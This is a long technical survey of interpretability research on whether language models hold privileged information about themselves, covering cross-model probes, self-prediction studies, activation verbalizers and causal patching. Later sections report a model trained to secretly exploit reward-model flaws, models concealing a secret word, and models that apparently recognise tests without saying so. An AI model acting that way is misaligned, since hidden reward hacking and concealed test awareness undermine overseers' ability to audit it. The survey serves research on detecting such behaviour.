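A cross-model baseline keeps the target's labels but replaces its activations with those of another model that reads the same text. Suppose the label is whether Llama will answer a question correctly. One probe predicts this from Llama's activations on the question, and another from Qwen's. The probes are trained separately, so the two models don't need to share a coordinate system. Qwen has learned many of the same facts as Llama, so its activations show roughly what a competent reader could get from the text. If the Llama probe does better, that is evidence of privileged information, meaning information about the target in its internal states that isn't available from its visible text.

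A gap can also appear because Llama's activations are better for probing in general. The researcher can test this by swapping the roles. If Llama's activations also predict Qwen's successes better than Qwen's own activations do, the advantage has little to do with which model's successes are being predicted. If there is no gap, the researcher didn't need the target's activations to make the prediction, but those activations may still contain the information.

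### Predicting which questions a model will get right

*Masked by Consensus* applies this baseline to three models of similar size: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered questions from five datasets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory in at most 32 tokens. MATH and GSM1K contain maths problems, for which the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The probes read the activation at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and the researchers averaged AUROC over every fifth layer. They also probed an embedding model, which turns text into a vector and doesn't answer questions.

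On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's. The exception was Gemma on factual questions, where its own activations led by about 0.02 AUROC in an extended run that added the larger Qwen-3-32B. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models' successes, so their advantage looks general. Much of the signal came from the names and nouns in the questions. When the researchers kept only these words, probes on the target model's activations retained 54% to 75% of their lead over chance on the factual datasets. A question about an obscure person is probably hard for every model, which would explain why another model's activations did so well.

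The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding a difference between using a model's own activations and using another model's. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe that detects from Qwen's activations that Qwen will fail can predict that Llama will fail too and usually be correct. The researchers therefore scored the same probes, without retraining them, only on disagreement subsets, the questions that one model of a pair answered correctly and the other didn't. On these subsets, the target's own activations did better than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they still had no advantage in maths.

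The paper's figure of about 5% for the factual gap is a share of the largest gap possible, not five points of AUROC. This is the measure Garg used for a probe's lead over the text, with a ceiling of 1. In the extended run, Gemma's gap on TriviaQA was 0.034 and its share was 6.8%, so the best other probe must have scored about 0.50, which is chance, and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same arithmetic, most of the own-model scores on factual disagreements were between 0.50 and 0.57. Nine of the twelve factual gaps in this run were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but a probe on the target was barely better than chance at predicting which of two disagreeing models would be right. These gaps are averages across layers. The gap was near zero in early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, as one would expect if it came from recalling facts. At the best layer,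 it reached 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA.

### Whether disagreement subsets handicap the other model

Scoring the probes only on questions where the models disagree can be misleading. Suppose Qwen and Llama each answer half of 100 questions correctly and have the same result on 80 of them. Qwen's activations perfectly predict whether Qwen will succeed, and Llama's activations contain no information about success. A probe trained to predict Llama's success from Qwen's activations will predict success whenever Qwen is about to succeed. Its AUROC is 0.8 over all the questions but 0 on the 20 disagreements, where all its predictions are wrong. A probe on Llama's activations performs at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Llama's activations therefore score 0.5 higher on the disagreements, even though they are uninformative.

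A gap on such a subset therefore shows that at least one of the two models has states that specifically track its own success, but it doesn't show which model. The gap appeared for every pair of the three models, which implies that at least two of them have such states. If only Gemma had them, for example, there would have been no gap between Qwen and Llama.

The paper answers the related objection that disagreements are harder questions, which might favour a model's own activations. It argues that difficulty should lower both probes' scores equally, whereas scores fell further for the probes on other models. This addresses difficulty but not the handicap, which would also lower the score of the other model's probe more.

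The models disagreed on an even larger share of maths questions, so the other model's probe faced the same handicap, yet no gap appeared. Selecting disagreements therefore evidently doesn't produce a gap unless some model's activations track its own success. The result also suggests that none of these models has an easily readable state specific to its own chances of success at the end of a maths question. The researchers' explanation is that difficulty in maths depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can read. Timing may also matter, because a model may already be recalling a fact by the last token of the question, while a maths answer depends on reasoning that it hasn't yet written. A probe that read activations partway through the reasoning might find a gap.

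Conditional probing on all the questions, with Qwen's activations as the baseline, would avoid the handicap. Any gain would have to come from something that Llama's activations add.

### Learning from other models' mistakes

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. They fine-tuned whole language models to predict correctness instead of training probes. A fine-tuned copy of Llama processes a question with nearly the same weights as the original, so it can use much of the same internal information without anyone extracting activations. After fine-tuning, Llama3-70B predicted from the question alone whether it would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned to make the same predictions about Llama, was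 right 78.2% of the time.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have worked about as well as using either model. When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's ability to answer more of the questions correctly.

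They then trained one eight-billion-parameter model on the records of eight target models. It was better at judging written answers than models of the same size each trained on a single target. Its AUROC was 0.890 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 0.865 on Gemma3-27B's, compared with 0.857 and 0.811 for the single-target models. The pooled model had as many training examples per target as the single-target models, so all its extra data came from other models. It makes sense that training on other models' answers helps, because whether a written answer is correct is a property of the text.

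These tests used all the questions, so they could easily have missed an effect that *Masked by Consensus* found only on questions where the models disagreed. Xiao and colleagues' result is probably more useful to someone who only wants to predict errors, because data on other models improved prediction across the whole test set. The target's own activations gave a small advantage on the factual questions where two models differ, which are about a fifth of the total.

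### Explaining the same activation with different models

Another type of comparison keeps the target's activations fixed but changes the model that describes them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted vectors from Llama-3.1-8B into several explainer models in place of a word. They trained the explainers to describe the text on which each vector is active. The training vectors were directions from a sparse autoencoder that already had descriptions. The test used other directions from the same autoencoder and full activations, which the explainers had not seen in training.

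To score a description, a separate model uses it to predict how active the vector will be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | New autoencoder directions | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
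| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned before training | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with no explanation training, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. However, every explainer received the same vectors, so Qwen and the 70B Llama scored low because they were worse at decoding the vectors, not because they lacked information.

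*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that this results from the architecture, because a model's layers already work in its own coordinates, while another model must first learn to translate them. The table supports this reply. Llama-3-8B, a different model with activations very similar to the target's, did almost as well as the target. The 70B model's score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 after Li and colleagues trained a linear map to bring the target's activations close to its own. On new autoencoder directions, the aligned 70B model matched the target. It may still trail on full activations because the alignment was poor. Its similarity to the target was still only 21%, compared with 97% for Llama-3-8B.

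General ability matters too. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B described Gemma-2-9B's features better than Gemma-2-9B itself did. A model that compared the descriptions with existing ones scored the instruction-tuned version 57 and Gemma-2-9B 43.

Shared coordinates still help someone build an explainer. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's. Benchmarks for verbalizers address the separate question of whether such descriptions contain more than a text reader could have supplied.

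### When no activation changes hands

Shared coordinates can't explain all of Li and colleagues' results. In another task, they replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations with those from a different prompt and trained explainers to predict the new output. The Qwen explainer was exactly right 64.0% of the time, and the Llama-3.1-8B explainer 54.1%. A Qwen explainer that never received the inserted activation still scored 59.9%, so more than half of Qwen's lead over Llama didn't come from decoding that activation.

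Their third task involved no vectors. The target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. With Qwen as the target, Qwen's predictions were an exact match 83.4% of the time and Llama's 58.1%. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%.

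A model could do this by answering the question as if the hint weren't there. Singh and colleagues call this self-simulation and relate it to a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, which found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. Another model can't simulate the target as easily because it would tend to give its own answers. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but deny that it is introspection in a strong sense, because the model only has to produce an answer, not represent its own internal states. They point out that classifying a review's sentiment also relies on hidden states but isn't considered introspection.

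### Conflicting tests of self-explanation

Explanations that models write without special training also seem to carry some information specific to the model that wrote them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease. Another model, the predictor, saw the answer and predicted the first model's answer about a similar patient, both with and without the first model's explanation. An explanation's gain is the share of the predictor's errors that it removes, which is a third if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Depending on the family, the gain was 30.2% to 35.9% with self-explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements. The advantage of self-explanations was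 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and was statistically significant in all five families.

About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore came from explanations that any capable model could have written. The rest amounts to roughly one more correct prediction per hundred, for predictors that were already right more than 70% of the time. Some of this remainder may come from reasoning text that a model writes before its explanation and other models never see. But the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, so this can't be the whole cause.

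In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude listed several factors, including low pay and a junior position. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer about a similar employee with longer service when given its explanation, and all five got it wrong when given Claude's. However, Claude was explaining its own answer, and its only information about GPT-5.2 was that their answers matched. The comparison shows that explanations reflect the priorities of the model that wrote them, but an observer who had studied GPT-5.2's past answers might have learned the same priorities.

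*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained to predict it. An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, edited the prompts, and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change a behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on 23,944 questions about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. On more than 1,300 new questions per target, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

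| Study | What the model had to do | What the other model had to go on | Advantage for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, hint task | Predict the answer without a hint | Training on the target's results | 25 points for Qwen, 7 for Llama |
| Mayne and colleagues | Write an explanation that helps predict similar answers | A matching answer of its own | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict whether an edit would change a behaviour | The same training as the target, and the target's response | None found |

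The other model's knowledge of the target could explain why Mayne and Karvonen got different results. In a study described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for fictional people with randomly assigned preferences, without ever stating those preferences. GPT-4o's reports of how heavily it weighed each factor correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, compared with 0.10 for an untrained model's guesses. But the researchers measured those weights by fitting a regression to GPT-4o's choices, so anyone with enough of its decisions could estimate them, even though someone who saw a single conversation could not.

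This doesn't explain the conflict between Li's and Karvonen's results, since both used the same two model families and trained the other model on the target. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure of the cause. They suggest that such effects may be fragile, noting that Binder and colleagues found no advantage on a hint task with a different pair of models. They also suggest that their questions are so varied that both models were still learning how the target generally behaves, and that a private signal might become useful only with more data.

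The two tasks also differ in how easily a model could simulate itself. In Li's task, the explainer had to name the target's answer, a single letter that a model can work out in one pass. Karvonen's models had to answer yes or no immediately to questions about how often a behaviour would occur in long responses to an edited prompt, and they could hardly simulate 30 such responses in one pass. They also saw the target's original response, which gave the other model a good deal of information that Li's explainers lacked. Li's results fit the self-simulation account only in part. When the question was just whether the answer would change, Llama's lead at predicting itself shrank to about 3 points, but Qwen's was still more than 16. Repeating the hint task with the target's answer visible to both models, and Karvonen's task with edits to one-letter questions, would help separate these explanations.

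## Translating activations into words with a second model

The explainers that Li and colleagues trained on Llama's vectors are verbalizers. A verbalizer's description can convey much more than a probe's score, and it may include things nobody had thought to look for. But a verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, and it writes fluently about almost anything, so a convincing description is weak evidence that the activation contained what it describes.

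### How verbalizers work

The simplest methods need no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, give a copy of the target model a prompt with a placeholder, such as "X is a city in". While the copy processes the prompt, the researcher replaces the placeholder's vector with an activation from the target. The copy then continues the prompt as if the placeholder were a word with the activation's meaning, so an activation from the word "Paris" might produce "France".

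*LatentQA*, also from 2024, fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Its training examples come from conversations with instructions for how the assistant should behave, such as acting like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the instructions determine the right answer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) also trains the verbalizer to classify texts and to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Token prediction needs no labels, so any text can provide examples. An activation oracle is a verbalizer with this broader training.

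Question-and-answer training only works where someone already knows the answers. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, avoid this by checking each description against the activation itself. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor, a copy of the target cut off at the layer that h came from, turns z into a vector r(z). Training reduces the average squared error of these vectors:

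L = average of ‖h − r(z)‖².

Chalnev independently arrived at much the same design. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* explains the design by analogy with translation, where a text translated into another language and back should end up close to the original.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions with a smaller error more likely. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

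FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the squared error is 0.18 and the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. Always returning the mean would score 0. Anthropic's autoencoders typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

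### When the description comes from the text

A method can read activations and still report only information in the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested this on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA received the target model's activations, while an untrained copy of the same model received the text. On Llama 3, both averaged 0.64. On Ministral, the verbalizer averaged 0.61 and the untrained copy 0.68. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 on Llama 3 and 0.27 on Ministral.

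A tie is unsurprising because the text-only model had the same weights as the target and could compute the same activations itself. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has extracted anything beyond the input, although the tie doesn't show that the activations lacked the facts.

The paper's inversion experiment shows one way a verbalizer could succeed. The researchers trained another copy of Llama 3 on 8.8 million passages to recover a text from its activations after layer 15. They then gave the recovered text, without any activations, to an ordinary Llama 3 and asked it the same questions. It again averaged 0.64. The verbalizer may not have worked this way, but recovering the words and then answering from general knowledge would have been enough to reach the same score.

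To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, the researchers invented people and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. In one version, each person's details matched the associations of their name. The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only model. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3%. With wholly invented names and details, its accuracy was 0% for all six attributes, even though the target had learned them.

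Training the verbalizer on the invented facts raised its average accuracy to about 24%. But a verbalizer trained this way averaged 27% on activations from a target that had not been trained on the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for part of both figures. The verbalizer's accuracy evidently depended on its own training, and there was no sign that training the target on the facts helped.

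Other verbalizers may do better. *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles recovered biographical facts and harmful tendencies that a model had acquired in fine-tuning, though the input text didn't mention them. The oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Their more varied training could explain the difference.

### What activation oracles can still detect

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tried the released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks unlike those the oracles were trained on. The answers were often too vague to check, and the oracles invented details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes came from what they call text inversion, in which an oracle works out the words near the activation and paraphrases them. Training on token prediction encourages this. On topics censored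 in Chinese models, the oracle's answers mostly reflected its own knowledge.

The researchers then designed three tasks in which nearby words wouldn't help, and the oracles performed at or barely above chance on all of them. When prompted to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, an oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. The oracles couldn't reliably detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user if the model's reasoning didn't mention the user. They also couldn't identify what information was missing from a logic puzzle.

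Some of this may be a scoring problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that the Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, one oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but ranking its answers by the gap between its "Yes" and "No" scores gave an AUROC of 0.83. Giving an oracle only one activation can also make it look worse than it is. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With those 50 activations, it outscored Qwen3-8B given the full text.

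Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to guess from the text of the first part but plausibly present in its activations. Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Adding activations from several layers, text written by the target and a stronger injected signal raised it further to 0.435. The new oracle's answers were also less vague and had fewer invented details.

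One test in the benchmark directly addresses text inversion by taking activations for the same tokens in different contexts and checking whether the oracle's answers change meaningfully. An oracle that only recovers nearby words would give the same answer each time. The new training substantially improved results on this test, although an oracle could also pass by recovering earlier parts of the text.

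None of this settles whether oracles provide any information beyond what is in the full text. Bauer and colleagues once trained a model on the same task using the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of that run to treat it as strong evidence. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

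Jakkli and colleagues found some signal in tasks closer to the oracles' training, such as predicting neighbouring tokens and choosing among plausible reasons for a change of direction. The most convincing case is detecting steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations. The oracles detected subtle steering before it had affected the text, when a reader of the text alone could not have detected it.

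### Evidence for natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description matters to the model's behaviour by editing one. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it. At the line break, before Opus had written the second line, the verbalizer's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus had already planned its rhyme. The experiment then had three steps:

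1. Edit the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. Run both descriptions through the reconstructor and subtract the original's vector from the edited one's, which gives a direction Δ.
3. Replace the activation h at the line break with h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength.

At high enough strength, Opus stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some lines came out garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

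The edited description contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the added vector may have just made those words more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, while a random vector had less effect. But Opus's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public interface.

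The audit findings are more persuasive where independent evidence supports them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to the response language well before Opus used it, and rarely to any other foreign language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. In another case, a calculator was rigged to return 492, but Opus reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand, and attribution graphs, which trace the influence of internal features, supported this.

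Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also set up an auditing game with a version of Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on invented documents about a fictional research paper on flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots, and had been taught to exploit those flaws secretly. An investigating agent with an autoencoder found the root cause without seeing the training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights contained knowledge of the fictional paper. The activations probably still mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The discovery is useful to an auditor either way, but it is weaker evidence about what a particular activation contained.

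Comparing two models' activations on the same text removes much of what the text contributes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. Translating the difference into text revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

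Descriptions can also bring out information that the target fails to report from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B guessed writers' age groups, native languages and historical periods. With almost all of 32 prompt wordings, it was more accurate from descriptions of its activations than from the writing itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that Qwen had computed but didn't state. A stronger reader could have inferred this information without access to Qwen, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen with the text alone.

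### Why a false description can reconstruct well

The reconstruction loss rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then interprets the activation as a decision to put bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the interpretation would not change the score, and replacing it with a false one would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

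The same objection applies to Anthropic's evidence that its models sometimes recognise tests without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those Opus never mentioned it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. This is good evidence that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state could be a belief about being tested, as the verbalizer describes it, or a representation of the prompts' artificial format.

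In 2026, researchers tested more directly whether false descriptions can reconstruct activations well. They used Anthropic's code to train two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. Claude wrote the initial summaries as usual for one, and was told to make every statement false for the other. After full training, the FVE was 0.70 with the normal summaries and 0.68 with the false ones, even though a Claude judge found 99.3% of the second verbalizer's claims about the text implausible.

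One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it invented the rest. An autoencoder that learned only from the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with those words, reached 0.67. When the researchers added the same irrelevant sentence to every summary, training removed it in fewer than 100 steps, so training seems to penalise wasted space much more than false claims.

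The normal verbalizer was not very truthful either. Only 7.6% of its claims were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% at the start. Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 did better, at 64% for claims about a text's theme and 24% for claims about specific details. Its rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for recurring themes, because claims repeated at several nearby tokens are more often true. They could check only claims about the text this way, so claims about the model's reasoning may be less reliable.

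*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether reconstruction can separate a true description from a similar false one. The test used the autoencoder's own reconstructor to turn each description into a vector, then checked which vector was closer to the real activation. The true description's vector was closer in all 320 comparisons with a description of a different activation. When the other description differed by a single false claim, the true one was closer 60.2% of the time, only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. Rewording the descriptions had little effect, so the verbalizer and reconstructor don't appear to have developed a private code.

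The second result depends on the verbalizer's original description being true. If the claim was already false before it was altered, neither version was true, and the reconstructor had no true description to favor. These verbalizers are often wrong, which could explain part of the poor result. False descriptions would also be a serious problem for anyone relying on them.

High reconstruction scores can also come from copying. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. A verbalizer that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens copied 11.2 tokens in a row on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. Longer training sometimes made descriptions less useful even as reconstruction improved, because they became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths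 problem. Rewarding true claims for the last 50 steps made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

### Controls for a verbalizer result

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Give the same question and the full text to the target and to a stronger model | Whether the description adds anything to the text |
| Run the verbalizer with no activation, or with one from an unrelated text | Whether the answer comes from the question or the verbalizer's own knowledge |
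| Use the same tokens in different contexts | Whether the verbalizer only recovers nearby words |
| Test facts that only the target has learned, then facts that only the verbalizer has learned | Whose knowledge the answers reflect |
| Train a probe on the same labels | Whether a much simpler reader would do as well |
| Change one claim and reconstruct the activation again | Whether the reconstruction score supports that claim |

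The text-only comparison matters most when someone wants to use a verbalizer in practice. Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 the target's transcript and asked it their questions about the effects of prompt edits. Opus did no better when it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

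The last control in the table should ideally use a reconstructor that wasn't trained alongside the verbalizer. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from reconstructors that were trained alongside it and ones that weren't, and evaluates each claim in a description separately.

A verbalizer should also come with a measure of confidence. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a model's secret word ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight attempts agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, but 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, likewise found that agreement among 20 answers gave the best-calibrated confidence for free text. When an auditor can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one works better. Agreement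 doesn't show that an answer came from the activation, though, because an oracle that ignores the activation can repeat the same guess every time.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recommends reporting what identifies a state separately from what explains its role, and marking untested explanations as hypotheses. It also recommends publishing the error rate for claims that can be checked against the text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. That is a sensible default, but a verbalizer could make fewer errors about reasoning than about the text.

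## Testing an explanation by changing the internal state

Probes and verbalizers can find information that the target never uses. Suppose the target works out from "Dallas" that the state is Texas and stores this in two places, but only one of them feeds into its answer. A probe would find Texas in both. A different prompt would change both at once, and a surrogate might store it elsewhere. To find out which copy the answer depends on, a researcher has to change one of them inside the target and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

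### Patching, steering and removal

Activation patching copies a state from one run of a model into another. Some researchers also use the term for other edits, but *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes reserving it for copying between inputs. Suppose the base prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the source prompt asks the same about Oakland. Let M be the log-probability of "Sacramento" minus that of "Austin". The effect of copying a state from the source run into the base run is

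recovery = (M(patched) − M(base)) / (M(source) − M(base)).

If M is −4 for the base prompt, 4 for the source prompt and 2 after patching, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and that it becomes unreliable when the two prompts have similar values of M.

A recovery near 1 shows that the copied vector is enough to change the answer in this context. It doesn't show which part of the vector changed it, because the vector also contains everything else that differs between the prompts. The result can even be trivial, since copying the final vector at the last token always gives a recovery of 1 because that vector alone determines the next-token probabilities.

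Steering and removal change a state along one direction w. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and removal subtracts whatever part of the state lies along it:

steering: h′ = h + αw

removal: h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

For h = (0.5, 3) and w = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (2.5, 3), and removal gives (0, 3).

| Intervention | If the output changes as predicted | If it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
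| Patching | The copied state can change the answer in this context | Later layers ignore the difference, or other states supply the same information |
| Steering | Pushing along the direction can influence the answer | The direction, layer or strength may be wrong, or the model may not use the direction |
| Removal | The answer depends on something along the direction | The later layers don't need it, or they have another copy |

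Critics objected that probes show only what information can be read from a model's internal state. One early response was to remove that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the vectors that BERT uses to predict words. They removed the directions the classifier relied on, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until the classifiers did little better than guessing the most common label.

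A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for guessing. Removing this information did not make BERT's word predictions less accurate (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. BERT's word predictions therefore seem to depend on parts of speech but not on phrase boundaries, at least from the layer where the information was removed onwards. Earlier layers may still have used the boundaries.

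The random control mattered most for grammatical relations, such as which noun is a verb's subject. Removing this information required removing 738 directions, which reduced accuracy to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the drop would have occurred whatever the directions encoded.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates this with an attribution graph, which maps how internal features contribute to one another and to the output for a single prompt.

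The features come from a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced transcoders in 2024 as wide layers, with few units active at a time, that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder therefore imitates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a state. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the cross-layer version used for Haiku. Each of its 30 million features takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one.

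The strength of a link in the graph is the source feature's activity multiplied by the weight between the two features on that prompt. If a Texas feature has an activity of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. The researchers hold attention fixed at the pattern Haiku used so that these contributions add up. As a result, the graph can't explain why Haiku attended to particular words. They also add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. These corrections make the replacement's output match Haiku's exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two share a mechanism.

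In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph in Haiku itself by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku give words that weren't capitals.

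For the swap, the researchers used a prompt about Oakland to find the California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step because Haiku produced the answer, not the transcoder. If the Texas step had existed only in the transcoder, the swap would probably not have produced California's capital.

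*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this only partly solves the problem of relying on a surrogate, because the researchers still changed Haiku along the transcoder's features. For example, the features labelled "California" could also push directly towards the word "Sacramento". The changes in other features are weaker evidence than the changed answer because, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, their procedure guarantees that some of these changes will match the graph.

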